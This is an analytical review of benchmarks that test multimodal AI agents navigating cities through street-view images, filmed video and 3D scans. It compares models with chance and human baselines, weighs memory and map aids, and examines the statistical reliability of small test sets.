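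It is also unclear how much the agent relies on the images once it has found its position. A model that knows its starting corner and the street plan could follow compass labels for many blocks without using the images, much as ORAR could follow map2seq directions without them. Dalal and colleagues did not test AgentNav without images, or with images only at every third junction, where it makes the separate localisation call.

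### A mental map or remembered routes

Dalal and colleagues describe AgentNav as drawing on a city-scale cognitive map, an internal picture of how places are connected that can be used to work out new routes and detours. The model might instead remember pieces of text, such as visitors' directions to the Empire State Building, and repeat them when they fit.

The models are unlikely to have memorised the test itself. Dalal and colleagues built new routes partly because older datasets such as Touchdown may be in the models' training data. The crawler also chose starting points partly at random, and few people are likely to have published directions from them. The model usually has to combine several facts about the city to get from an arbitrary junction to the goal.

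In the numbered part of Manhattan's grid, though, the model can do this without much of a map, because the goal's address and a few rules about streets and avenues are enough. The route down Broadway to One World Trade Center is better evidence that the model knows the city, because the streets there have names and the model listed eleven of them from memory. Dalal and colleagues do not report how many of the New York routes lie outside the numbered grid, or how well the agent did on them.

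The destinations are also famous. The published examples include Times Square, the United Nations headquarters, Tokyo Station, the Belvedere Palace in Vienna and the Ponte Estaiada, a bridge in São Paulo. The model is likely to know where all of these are, but it still failed on about 70% of routes in Tokyo and São Paulo, so knowing where a famous place is isn't enough to reach it. Because the destinations are famous, the results don't show how well the agent would find an ordinary dentist's office or school in New York, whose address it might not know.

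Blocking a street on the planned route would test the cognitive map more directly. An agent with a good map should find a sensible detour and name the streets it will use, while one that remembers only standard directions should do much worse, especially where the streets are irregular. Ending the same routes at obscure destinations, and giving the agent their addresses, would show whether it can plan to any point in the city or mainly to places that people often write about.

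## Searching for a place that meets a need

AgentNav starts with the name of a famous destination and can often recall its address. Someone who is thirsty on an unfamiliar street has to think of places that sell drinks, look for one and recognize it. *CitySeeker* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models can do this in street-view images. As *IntentionNav* (2026) notes about similar searches indoors, an agent can fail separately at working out what to look for, at exploring, and at pinpointing the target.

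### The routes and the requests

Wang and colleagues prepared 6,440 routes in eight urban areas, including parts of Beijing, Hong Kong, London and New York. They placed a node every 20 m and linked each shop, station or other facility to all nodes within 50 m of it. The shortest path to the target takes 5 to 25 steps, or roughly 100 to 500 m. The researchers checked by hand that the target could be seen or inferred from the last node of each route and that no other suitable place lay along the way. They tested 27 models on 1,257 of the routes.

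Some requests express a need, such as "I'm feeling thirsty", but most name a kind of place or a brand, and the agent has to find the nearest one. For each need, the researchers listed places that would satisfy it and asked 120 people in several regions whether they agreed. For thirst, 92% accepted a convenience store, but only 45% accepted a shopping mall. The researchers report average agreement of 83%, although the figures they list for individual places average about 76%.

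### Deciding each step without memory

At each node, the model answers up to two prompts. The first shows the whole panorama, and the model judges whether the scene satisfies the request. If the answer is no, the second prompt shows one image per exit, and the model picks the most promising exit. The model also rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The run ends when the model stops the search or after 35 steps.

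In the main condition, Wang and colleagues don't let the agent keep notes or see earlier images, so that they can isolate how well the model reasons about what is in front of it. The agent retains only its heading from the previous step. The second prompt labels the exits as front, left, right or back, with an instruction to go back only if there is no better option. This is the hardest of the four position conditions in the first section, and without memory the agent has even less help than usual.

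In one New York run, GPT-4o has to find a toilet. At the fifth step it sees a McDonald's, but reports that no toilet is visible and moves on. At the sixth it sees the McDonald's again and reports that it may have toilets, but still continues. At the seventh it concludes that the McDonald's probably has a toilet, and stops. The fact that restaurants have toilets was evidently part of the model's knowledge all along, but the model did not use it consistently.

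### Better than chance, but not by much

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended within 50 m of the target node for the best model (Qwen2.5-VL-32B), an agent that chose exits at random, and people. The numbers of routes are derived from the published percentages.

| Request | Example | Routes | Best model (%) | Random (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facility | Restaurant | 465 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 31.8 |
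| Brand | Starbucks | 161 | 30.4 | 10.6 | 36.5 |
| Public transport | Subway station | 56 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 34.9 |
| Place to be inferred | Toilet | 176 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 19.7 |
| Need | "I'm feeling thirsty" | 228 | 24.1 | 14.9 | 31.5 |
| Accessible place | Bank with accessible entrance | 67 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Subjective quality | Romantic restaurant | 104 | 20.2 | 13.5 | 29.8 |
| All requests | | 1,257 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 30.1 |

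GPT-4o reached 18.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The best model succeeded on 21.1% of routes. People succeeded on only 30.1%, so the task is hard for them too. Random choice succeeded on 13.9%, whereas in the tests by Zeng and colleagues it almost never reached the goal. It did better here mainly because some targets are closer to the start. After 35 random moves along a single street, an agent would typically be about six nodes, or 120 m, from its start, which is far enough to reach some of the nearer targets. The best model therefore closed only 44% of the gap between chance and human performance, and 12 of the 27 models did worse than chance.

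The size of the target area also affects the comparison. With a radius of 40 m, Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeds twice as often as random choice (17.7% against 8.8%), but with 60 m its lead is smaller (24.9% against 19.2%). Even 50 m is generous, because the target node can be 50 m from the shop, so an agent can succeed while standing about 100 m from the door. *MAPS* (Ruan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a business directory from street photographs. Correctly matched businesses were an average of 38.6 m from the camera's recorded position, and 83% were within 50 m. This suggests that an agent 100 m away would often be unable to see the place it was counted as finding.

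A second measure counts how often the agent finished at a place of the right kind, even if it was not the intended one. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did so on only 6.2% of routes, so at least 70% of its successes within 50 m were at nodes that did not count as the right kind of place. Random choice scored 3.2% and people scored 13.5%. The best model was GPT-4o-mini with 7.6%, although it had done worse than chance under the 50 m rule. It tended to walk a long way, so it may often have found a suitable place other than the nearest one. A below-chance score under the 50 m rule therefore does not prove that a model searches badly.

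The human baseline also has limits. It comes from ten students, three of whom had lived in at least three of the cities. They had the same views and 35-step limit as the models, but unlike the models, they could remember previous corners. Some of their lead may therefore come from memory rather than a better understanding of streets.

### Brand names and hidden toilets

The best model succeeded most often on routes to brands. It completed 30.4% of them, 20 points above chance, probably because a Starbucks sign is easy to recognise and leaves little to infer. On routes to places such as toilets and cash machines, which may be inside another building, it succeeded on 14.2%, or 25 routes against 19 for random choice. Random choice succeeded at almost the same rate for both kinds of request, so the targets were probably about equally easy to find by accident. People also did much worse when they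 had to infer the place.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are good at direct recognition and weak at common-sense inference. On their second measure, however, GPT-4o did slightly better on the routes that required inference. It finished at the right kind of place on 10.2% of those routes and 8.7% of the brand routes, compared with 1.7% and 4.4% for random choice. GPT-4o may have found other buildings that were likely to have a toilet, which would count as failures under the 50 m rule.

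Expressing a request as a need did not seem to make it harder. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 24.1% of these routes and on 22.2% of those to ordinary facilities. It can evidently work out that a thirsty person might want a café, but it may have more trouble recognising less obvious options. The researchers attributed 32.9% of the model's errors in failed runs to drawing too few or too many conclusions about what a place offers, such as overlooking that a Starbucks has Wi-Fi. Wrong turns at important junctions accounted for 22.8%, stopping too early or walking past the target for 17.7%, and visual mistakes for 14.6%. Assigning errors to these categories takes some judgement. For example, treating a CVS Pharmacy as a convenience store was classed as "overthinking", although many branches sell snacks and drinks.

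Signs are useful landmarks only if the agent can read them. Ruan and colleagues tested how well models extract business names from images of Chinese streets. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On dashcam images, which are often blurred or taken at an angle, GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.71. On clearer pictures of shop fronts, GPT-4.1 improved to 0.58, while Qwen3.5-Plus stayed at 0.71. This method misses businesses without a visible sign, and many of the places that Wang and colleagues ask their agents to infer have no sign of their own.

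Familiarity with local streets may matter as well. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 26% of routes in Beijing and 15% in New York, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 7% and 13%. New York's regular grid is probably not the main reason GPT-4o-mini did better there, since Qwen did worse. Translating the prompts into Chinese did not consistently help. The most likely explanation is that the models saw different amounts of each city's streets and signs in training, though the samples are small.

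### Loops and drift

Many of the models visited the same nodes repeatedly. Some took paths 40% to 60% longer than necessary, and longer runs strayed from the correct route in increasingly unpredictable ways. Loops are hard to avoid without memory. If a model always gives its most likely answer, as some did in these tests, it will make the same choice whenever it returns to a node with the same heading, because it receives the same prompt. It then repeats the loop until it runs out of steps. Circling a square block with sides of 100 m takes 20 steps, so one loop can use most of the steps allowed.

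The instruction to avoid going back prevents the simplest loop, in which the agent walks back and forth between two nodes. It may also cause drift, because it tells an agent that has taken a wrong street to keep going. GPT-4o-mini finished an average of 202 m from the target, compared with 112 m for random choice. An agent that keeps choosing the wrong direction can end up much farther away than one that wanders at random. Final distance alone is a poor measure of skill, since people finished 144 m away on average and still succeeded more often than any model.

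People also walked in loops. They told the researchers that they had been confused by streets that looked alike and had forgotten where they had been. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the "perfect memory" of an AI agent, although the agent in their main condition has no memory.

### Three kinds of remedy

The researchers tried to reduce these failures by letting the agent backtrack, describing the surroundings to it, or giving it a memory. They tested five models on 650 routes. The table shows the success rate within 50 m for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the average for all five models.

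| Remedy | What the agent's code or prompt adds | Best model (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Backtracking when unsure | The model's own confidence | 21.9 | 15.5 |
| Backtracking when moving away | The true distance to the target | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Backtracking with a hint | Confidence, then the best direction | 23.1 | 17.4 |
| Graph of the area | The correct route mixed with other attempts | 21.2 | 16.6 |
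| Relative positions | The same routes as directions and distances | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| Notes from adjacent nodes | Earlier attempts at the same search | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| Notes from within 50 m | Earlier attempts and the current position | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| Recent history | The last three steps, with coordinates | 25.4 | 18.9 |

Backtracking when unsure is the only method that relies entirely on the agent's own evidence. If the model's confidence averages less than 0.75 over three steps, the code returns the agent to an earlier node where the model was more confident. This added an average of only 1.3 points, and it made one of the smaller models worse. Models may be too confident for it to work. In the four published sample runs, every confidence score is between 0.85 and 0.95, even at steps where the model sees nothing relevant and is more or less guessing.

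The other two backtracking methods use an oracle, which gives the agent information about the target's location that it would not have without GPS or a known destination. One method sends the agent back after its distance from the target has grown for three steps in a row. The other points the agent along the shortest path after it has backtracked. Even with this information, the methods helped surprisingly little. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 3.2 points from the hint, which could be due to chance on 650 routes.

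GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions of the area from the correct route and from attempts by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they also contain hidden help. A graph of how the nodes connect raised the average slightly, but rough directions and distances between nodes made almost no difference. The descriptions apparently don't mark which route is correct, so the agent may know the layout better without knowing where to go.

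### Restoring memory

Memory produced the largest gains, but in two of its three versions the agent first makes several attempts at the same search without memory. On its final attempt, it can look up what it saw, thought and chose at nearby nodes. This is more like returning to a neighbourhood than visiting it for the first time. The records also include which moves succeeded and failed. If the researchers used the true target to judge success, the records would give the agent some information about the target's location.

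Recent history is a fairer test, because it covers only the current attempt. Including it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 19.9% to 25.4% and did about as well on average as the best form of rehearsal. It provides coordinates, which the main condition withholds. But three steps of history are too few to show that the agent has just walked round a block, so preventing long loops probably isn't the main benefit. The history also includes the model's earlier reasoning, so an agent that has noticed shops down a side street can keep heading for them after they disappear from view, instead of starting its search again at each node.

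Combining recent history with the graph and the two oracle forms of backtracking raised the best model's score to only 27.4%. Memory alone gave most of that improvement.

Other experiments also suggest that what an agent remembers matters more than how much. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, tested agents on recorded city walks. Adding a history of past observations and moves raised success only from 78.3% to 78.7%. Adding an intermediate goal, such as reaching the middle of the block to see the shops on the left, raised it to 80.8%, and updating this goal during the walk raised it to 82.4%. Their agents had little chance to walk in loops, because straying more than a metre from the recorded positions ended the episode. A plain history would probably help more in an open street network, as AgentNav's memory did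 in New York.

Indoor tests give similar results, though rooms are much smaller than neighbourhoods. In *Think, Remember, Navigate* (2025), removing the record of recent actions cut the success rate from 54.3% to 44.0% on one set of buildings, and agents got stuck going back and forth between the same options. That test had only 50 episodes. *MarvisNav* (2026) compared ways of presenting memory to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The success rate was 73.6% with a written summary of the last ten nodes, 76.5% with markers on places already visited, and 81.2% with the state of exploration drawn onto the available choices. A model may make better use of its memory when it doesn't have to match a written history to the images.

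Memory in the prompt can also be redundant. In *AnchorVLN* (2026), removing the list of visited places from a robot's prompt barely changed its revisit rate, at 27% against 28%. The robot's code already refused to repeat directions it had tried, so the model did not need a record of them.

### When a map made things worse

Wang and colleagues also gave two models far more help with position than any of these remedies did. At every step, the agent saw the street view alongside a map much like a navigation app's, centred on its current position and showing its heading and the full planned route to the target. The researchers prompted the models to work out the next move from the map and then choose the matching view.

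With a route drawn on the map, success fell from 21.1% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 18.3% to 11.7% for GPT-4o, and both models did worse than an agent that chose at random. They often failed to relate the map to the street. When the agent faced north and the route led south, they had difficulty choosing the view behind them. Sometimes a model correctly read a left turn from the map but then chose the view straight ahead, although the prompt identified the view on the left. Models also estimated that they were close to the target when they had barely started.

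The researchers argue that the map improved route-following but distracted the models from looking for a suitable place. Their evidence for better route-following is a measure of how far the agent's path departs from the correct one, which fell from 147 to 54 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But the measure can also be low because an agent hardly moved. A small LLaVA model without a map, which stopped after an average of five steps, scored 50 and succeeded on 6.9% of routes, almost the same as Qwen's results with the map. Stopping too early would also fit the models' false belief that they had nearly arrived. Neglecting the search is a less convincing explanation, because the drawn route led to the target and an agent that followed it to the end would not have needed to search.

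The result is strong evidence that these two models could not use a map reliably, even with their position and heading marked on it. It is weaker evidence about how much knowing their position helps, because the map, the route and the instruction to consult them first were introduced together. Watanabe and colleagues isolate the effect of the position marker more directly in Akihabara.

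## Exploring Akihabara with and without a position marker

Watanabe and colleagues tested the effect of a position marker more directly than Wang and colleagues did. In *360CityArena*, their August 2026 Akihabara benchmark, they ran GPT-5 on the same tasks with and without a map that showed the agent's position. The two conditions give the most and the least help with position on the scale in the first section.

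### A district on video

Takenawa, Sugimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating a Realistic Virtual World for Large Scale Urban Exploration*, describe how they built this kind of environment. Someone walks each street in both directions with a 360-degree camera overhead. Software then estimates the camera's position in every frame, finds where recordings cross, and cuts the videos there. It also blurs faces and edits out the person carrying the camera.

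The 602 clips of Akihabara cover an area of about 750 m north to south and 650 m east to west. Pedestrians and cars move, unlike in Street View, but the agent can only travel along the filmed paths. Red arrows mark the available streets at each junction, and when the agent picks one, the view jumps to another clip. About 11% of the agents' actions involved such a jump. Watanabe and colleagues checked whether the jumps caused failures and found no clear case.

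Most of the simulators in earlier sections give the agent a separate image for each exit. In Akihabara the agent has a single camera view, which it controls. It can turn by about 30°, 60° or 90°, tilt up or down, walk a short, medium or long distance, follow a red arrow, or give its answer. It keeps written notes and updates them at every step. In the standard condition it also receives a street map with a red arrow showing its position and heading.

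An attempt ends after 50 actions, including camera movements. Looking in all four directions and facing forward again takes four actions. The hardest map routes have nine decision points on average, so an agent that did this at each one would use 36 of its 50 actions on looking. The simulator also ends an attempt if the agent repeats one action 20 times without moving, or if five moves in a row take it away from the goal.

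### Seven kinds of task

There are 25 tasks of each kind. Eight annotators who had visited Akihabara wrote them and checked that each one was solvable.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Grid localisation | Find the cell where it started on a 5 × 5 grid | The exact cell |
| Search by name | Walk to a named shop or other landmark nearby | Within 10 m |
| Search by photo | Walk to the same landmarks, each shown in a photograph | Within 10 m |
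| Map following | Walk to a goal marked on a street map | Within 20 m |
| Written directions | Follow instructions from junction to junction | Within 10 m |
| Counting | Count objects, such as the vending machines around a block | Partial credit for close answers |
| Relational question | Find a nearby landmark and name, say, the shop across the street | The correct name |

Map following has a wider threshold because the goal marker covers part of the map. For counting, Watanabe and colleagues compare the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and award a tenth of a point for each limit the error is below. If there are eight vending machines and the agent reports seven, the error is 12.5%, which is below eight of the limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

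### Far below people who know the area

The researchers tested six models. The table shows, in per cent, the scores of the two models with the highest averages, the best score from any of the six on each task, and the human testers' score.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Best of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid localisation | 8 | 12 | 12 | 68 |
| Search by name | 16 | 28 | 28 | 64 |
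| Search by photo | 48 | 36 | 48 | 92 |
| Map following | 0 | 0 | 4 | 92 |
| Written directions | 8 | 8 | 12 | 88 |
| Counting | 2.4 | 24 | 24 | 45.2 |
| Relational question | 32 | 12 | 32 | 92 |
| Average | 16.3 | 17.1 | – | 77.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average, but it leads GPT-5 only because of counting. On the other six tasks, GPT-5 averages 18.7% and Gemini 16.0%. All six models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

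The human testers were five students who had been to Akihabara before or went there regularly. Watanabe and colleagues call them local experts and treat their score as an upper reference point. A stranger would probably do worse, especially at grid localisation, where remembering the streets helps directly. Even these students found only 16 of the 25 landmarks by name.

Local knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the gap in map following. The map shows the start and the goal, so someone who can read it shouldn't need to know the district. The routes are also short, averaging 124 m for the easy ones and 347 m for the hard ones. Still, five of the six models completed none of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed one. Few of these failures can have been near misses, because moving the threshold between 15 and 25 m changed the scores by no more than two percentage points.

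GPT-5 reached the goal on two of the 25 routes with written directions. Both were among the easy ones.

### Grid localisation was close to guesswork

If the grid covers the whole area evenly, each cell is about 150 m by 130 m. Identifying the right cell requires much more precision than naming the right city, but the agent also has much more information than a single photograph provides. It has a map of the area, and it can walk around and read signs for up to 50 steps before answering.

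The models hardly used these advantages. Picking cells at random would give the right answer 4% of the time, or once in 25 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, was right three times (12%). A random guesser would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and at least one of six random guessers would do so about 38% of the time. Together, the six models gave eight correct answers in 150 attempts, against six expected from guessing. Gemini's score is therefore no real evidence that it could work out where it was.

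The question is hard partly because it is about where the agent started. An agent that walks to a recognisable corner must then work backwards through its own turns to find its starting point. The scoring is also strict, since an answer just across a cell boundary counts as wrong. But the human testers faced the same question and got 17 of 25 right.

Watanabe and colleagues list no result without location for this task, presumably because a position marker would give away the answer.

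### Finding a restaurant by photo or by name

GPT-5 found 12 of the 25 landmarks when it had a photograph and four when it had a name. The landmarks were the same in both tests, and a gap of eight is unlikely to be chance even with so few landmarks. People also did better with photographs, finding 23 instead of 16. But InternVL3.5-8B found five either way, and the larger InternVL3.5-38B found four by name and none by photograph.

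In one task, the agent has to find a branch of the restaurant chain Jonathan's. Given only the name, GPT-5 passed a takeaway shop called Hotto Motto and guessed that the restaurant was on the floor above. It looked up and found nothing. It then mostly tilted the camera up and down, with a brief look to the right, until it ran out of steps.

Given the photograph, GPT-5 walked past the same takeaway shop. The picture showed a corner building with blue and white vertical stripes and a red sign, so the agent headed for a large junction. It spotted the stripes at step 16 and arrived at step 29.

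With the photograph, the agent could evidently work out what kind of place to head for and what to look for from a distance. A name helps only once the agent is close enough to read the sign, unless the model can already locate the place from its training. That is less likely for one branch of a restaurant chain, which is much more obscure than AgentNav's destinations.

### Removing the map with the marker

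To test the effect of location information, Watanabe and colleagues ran GPT-5 again without it. They seem to have removed the whole live map, not only the arrow that marked the agent's position. In the map-following task, the agent still had a task map showing the start and the goal, so this task comes closest to isolating the arrow's effect. The table gives the number of successes out of 25.

| Task | With live map | Without live map | Change on removal |
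|---|---|---|---|
| Search by name | 4 (16%) | 6 (24%) | +2 |
| Search by photo | 12 (48%) | 11 (44%) | −1 |
| Map following | 0 (0%) | 1 (4%) | +1 |
| Written directions | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Relational question | 8 (32%) | 12 (48%) | +4 |

The score on counting questions fell from 2.4% to 0. Over 25 questions, 2.4% is a total of 0.6 points, which one fairly close answer could account for.

The increase from 32% to 48% on relational questions looks like evidence that the marker does harm, but it comes from only four questions. Suppose that exactly four answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, which is the pattern most favourable to that conclusion. If the map made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all four would go the same way with probability

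$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

If other answers also changed in both directions, which is likely, the evidence is weaker still. This probability would fall below the conventional 5% threshold only with at least six changes in the same direction and none in the other. The changes of one or two tasks in the other rows are even weaker evidence.

The usual formula for error bars can make results from such small tests look more certain than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the formula usually produces intervals that are too narrow. For a score of 0 out of 25, like GPT-5's in map following, it gives a margin of error of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which can be calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely at first and then updating on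 the results. By this method, GPT-5's true success rate in map following with the marker could be as high as about 13%. For relational questions, the effect of the live map could be anywhere from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 40.

The comparison is more informative about large benefits. Over the five tasks in the table, GPT-5 succeeded in 26 of 125 attempts with the live map and 32 of 125 without it. The same Bayesian method puts the map's average effect between a gain of about 6 points and a loss of about 15, so the map is very unlikely to help enough to bring GPT-5 near the human score. In map following, where knowing one's position should matter most, the marker cannot have added more than about 13 points, because the score with it was so low.

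Researchers would need about 290 separate tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, such as a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. Running GPT-5 several times on the existing 25 tasks would also help a little, because its answers vary from run to run.

### Why the marker didn't help

Watanabe and colleagues think that agents struggle to connect their position on the map with what they see in the street. If so, the position marker is useful in principle, but an agent that misreads it may turn the wrong way with more confidence.

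Other tests make this plausible. In a test by Wang and colleagues, two older models did worse with a live map. They only had to choose among labelled views, so clumsy camera control can't explain that result. GPT-5 often misjudged the camera's heading in a test by Shin and colleagues that required no walking. Explicit links between map and view seem to help somewhat, at least indoors. In *InsightMap* (2026), a trained agent succeeded in 54.1% of episodes when its map showed its position and past path. Adding numbers that matched its earlier views to places on the map raised its success rate to 56.9%.

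Poor exploration and control could also hide any benefit of the marker. An agent that knows exactly where it is will still fail if it stares at one building or overshoots its goal. To find out what went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash examine the images, maps and written reasoning from failed attempts by three models. People then checked its labels and chose one main cause for each failure:

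- **Action:** the agent overshot, chose the wrong action or answered too early.
- **Grounding:** it was confused about its position or heading.
- **Perception:** it failed to recognise an object.
- **Exploration:** it got stuck or went in circles.
- **Planning:** it missed an instruction or requirement.

GPT-5 failed 57 of the 75 tasks in grid localisation and the two landmark searches. Exploration was the main cause of 55% of these failures, or about 31, and action of 12%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL3.5-38B had more trouble with basic control, and action errors made up around 40% of their failures. Grounding, the category closest to the researchers' explanation, accounted for 15% to 21% of Gemini's failures, depending on the group of tasks.

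These figures may understate the problem of matching the map to the view, because each failure gets only one label. An agent that misreads the map and then walks in a circle could be counted under exploration. The Jonathan's example does fit the exploration label well, though. The agent wrongly assumed that the restaurant was upstairs and kept looking there, and knowing its own position better would not have corrected that assumption.

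GPT-5's results with written directions are stronger evidence of problems with exploration and control. An agent can follow written directions without using a map, so if map reading were GPT-5's main weakness, GPT-5 would do much better with them than in map following. It succeeded on only two of 25 routes, with or without the live map, so something other than map reading must have caused most of those failures.

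The marker may also be less useful for some of these tasks than it seems. It shows where the agent is, but in a landmark search the agent doesn't know where the goal is. The relational questions are about landmarks that are right nearby, according to the prompt, and the answer is a name the agent has to read off a sign. There was little reason to expect a marker to help with either, so the lack of a benefit on these tasks is weak evidence that the agents have trouble with maps.

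Following a map requires the agent to relate its position to the goal, but the rule about moving away from the goal may have limited how much the marker could help. A marker is especially useful after a wrong turn, because it lets a traveller notice the mistake and go back. If the wrong street takes five moves to walk, the simulator ends the attempt before the agent can recover. In the tests by Dalal and colleagues, by contrast, a wrong turn caused only a delay.

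Exploration and control therefore seem to explain more of GPT-5's failures than map reading does, although map reading is probably an obstacle too. Researchers could separate them by replacing the map with a correct sentence at each junction, such as "the goal is 120 m away, behind you and to the left", so that GPT-5 no longer had to match the map to its view. If it then completed most of the map routes, its main problem would be reading the map. If it still failed, the cause would be how it looks around, moves and decides that it has arrived.

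## Walking freely through a model of Hong Kong

The agents in Akihabara could only travel along filmed paths, and GPT-5 still had trouble exploring. The agents in *UrbanGround* walk freely through a three-dimensional scan of Hong Kong, where walls, railings and slopes can stop them. They can open a map that marks their position but shows no route.

On a street graph, an agent that picks the east exit always reaches the next node. In the Hong Kong model, it must also find a walkable path there. If it starts down the middle of a pavement 2 m wide with its heading wrong by 10°, it will drift 1 m sideways after about 6 m and reach the kerb or a wall. Finding a path is harder in Hong Kong than in most cities because it is steep and densely built, and its pedestrian routes keep switching between street level and raised walkways. The direct line to a goal can end at a railing when the actual route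 starts at a ramp behind the agent.

### How the agent moves

The researchers used two public datasets from Hong Kong's Lands Department. One is a textured surface of the whole territory, reconstructed from aerial photographs taken at an angle. The game engine Unity displays this surface and uses it to calculate collisions. The other is a network of pedestrian routes with their heights. Agents can leave this network, and the researchers used it to measure how much of the time agents stayed where pedestrians are supposed to be.

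At each step the agent receives its instructions, the current view and a text record of what it has seen and done, then chooses one action. It can walk or sprint for up to two seconds, turn or tilt the camera, jump, or open the map. It can also turn while walking, so a two-second move with a turn of 45° per second leaves it facing 90° from its original heading. The simulation pauses while the model generates its response, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage.

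On long routes, the map marks the goal as well as the agent's position. The prompt doesn't mention a heading arrow. An agent that is unsure which way it faces can walk a few metres and check how its marker has moved, but opening and closing the map each use an action.

A navigation run ends when the agent arrives, decides to stop or has used 150 actions. For a single named goal, arriving means getting within 15 m. The action limit allows at most 300 seconds of movement, which is about 420 m at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, or more if the agent sprints. Looking around and checking the map also use actions, which reduces that distance.

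Human testers completed every task within the same limit, so all the tasks are possible. But the testers had built the tasks themselves and corrected any problems they found, so this result doesn't measure a human success rate. A stranger to the area might well fail some of the tasks.

### Thirteen kinds of task

The 810 tasks range from questions about the immediate surroundings to trips with several stops. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. In the table, the number of tasks of each kind is calculated from the published percentages.

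| Task | Number | What the agent has to do | Success, worst to best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 80 | Identify something near the start | 75.0–93.8 |
| Orientation | 60 | Say in which direction something lies | 23.3–58.3 |
| Active exploration | 80 | Look around nearby to answer a question | 46.3–82.5 |
| Short route | 80 | Reach a goal visible from the start | 15.0–81.3 |
| Long route | 80 | Reach a goal several streets away | 0–5.0 |
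| Written directions | 50 | Follow turn-by-turn instructions | 6.0–42.0 |
| Restricted route | 30 | Reach a goal without crossing closed roads | 0–6.7 |
| Place search | 60 | Find, say, the nearest public toilet | 8.3–36.7 |
| Need | 60 | Find a place to deposit money, for example | 3.3–15.0 |
| Appointments | 60 | Visit several places in order and on time | 0–3.3 |
| Several stops | 60 | Visit several places in any order | 0–3.3 |
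| New road closure | 30 | Change route when a road closes | 0–3.3 |
| Pedestrians | 80 | Complete a long route among moving people | 0–3.8 |

### Recognising a place without knowing its direction

Models were good at recognising their surroundings. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 93.8% of the recognition questions correctly, and even the weakest model answered 75%. Orientation was much harder. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash shared the best score, 58.3%, on four-option questions where guessing would score 25%. Three of the 12 models did not do clearly better than guessing.

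Some orientation questions ask whether a place is ahead, behind, left or right, relative to the direction the agent faced at the start. The agent can turn to look for the place, but it must then account for its turns. If it has turned 120° to the right and sees a bank 30° left of straight ahead, the bank is 120° − 30° = 90° to the right of its original heading. The agent chooses its turns in degrees and has a record of them, so it can find its exact heading by dead reckoning, using only simple arithmetic. The low scores suggest that many models can't reliably combine what they see with even a perfect record of their movements.

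Models did better on active-exploration questions, which required them to look for evidence nearby. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.5% of these correctly. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to identify the bank next to the pharmacy Beijing Tong Ren Tang. It found the pharmacy, approached the shop fronts and correctly answered Bank of East Asia. On the way, it walked straight across the road instead of using the pedestrian route.

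The researchers see this as part of the agents' wider tendency to put a quick answer ahead of traffic rules. They cite the recognition tasks, in which agents spent only 63% to 70% of their time on the pedestrian network. But these tasks don't require walking, and all 12 models have similar scores, as one would expect if many of the starting points were off the network. In active exploration, where agents had to walk, they stayed on the network more than 90% of the time.

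### From a visible goal to one several streets away

GPT-5.6 Luna reached 65 of the 80 goals that were visible from the start. On long routes it reached four of 80, the best result of the 12 models. Together, the models reached the goal in 12 of 960 attempts on these routes.

A model's recognition score barely predicted how well it navigated. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best recognition score but reached only 23.8% of visible goals, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15 points lower on recognition and reached 81.3%. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 75% of visible goals, and Claude Opus 5 reached 48.8%. The researchers suggest that small differences in how well models recover from mistakes grow during a run, because each action determines what the agent sees next.

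Results at dusk also suggest that poor vision is not the models' main problem. Their average score on all the local questions fell from 66% to 57%, but their average success rate on short routes fell only from 47% to 44%.

Written directions seemed to help a good deal. Kimi K3 followed 42% of them to the end but completed only 3.8% of long routes without directions. However, the routes with directions may have been shorter, and success on them fell as the distance to the goal increased.

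Eleven of the 12 models did worse on requests that expressed a need than on requests for a kind of place, whereas Wang and colleagues found little difference in their street-view searches. The two kinds of request in Hong Kong involve different destinations, so the wording may not be the only cause of the gap.

### How agents lose their progress

More than half of the long attempts ended nearer to the goal than they started, but an agent that wandered off in a random direction would also end up nearer almost half the time. GPT-5.5 finished nearer in 46 of 80 runs, which could easily be chance. On average, it still had 98.9% of the original distance to go.

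Its closest approach to the goal is better evidence that it had some sense of direction. The researchers went back over the same 80 runs and scored each one at the recorded point nearest to the goal. At that point, GPT-5.5 had an average of 67.3% of the distance left. The runs divide into three groups of almost equal size:

- In 26 runs, it never got at least a fifth closer to the goal.
- In 27 runs, it got at least a fifth closer but lost that gain by the end.
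- In 27 runs, it was still at least a fifth closer when the run ended.

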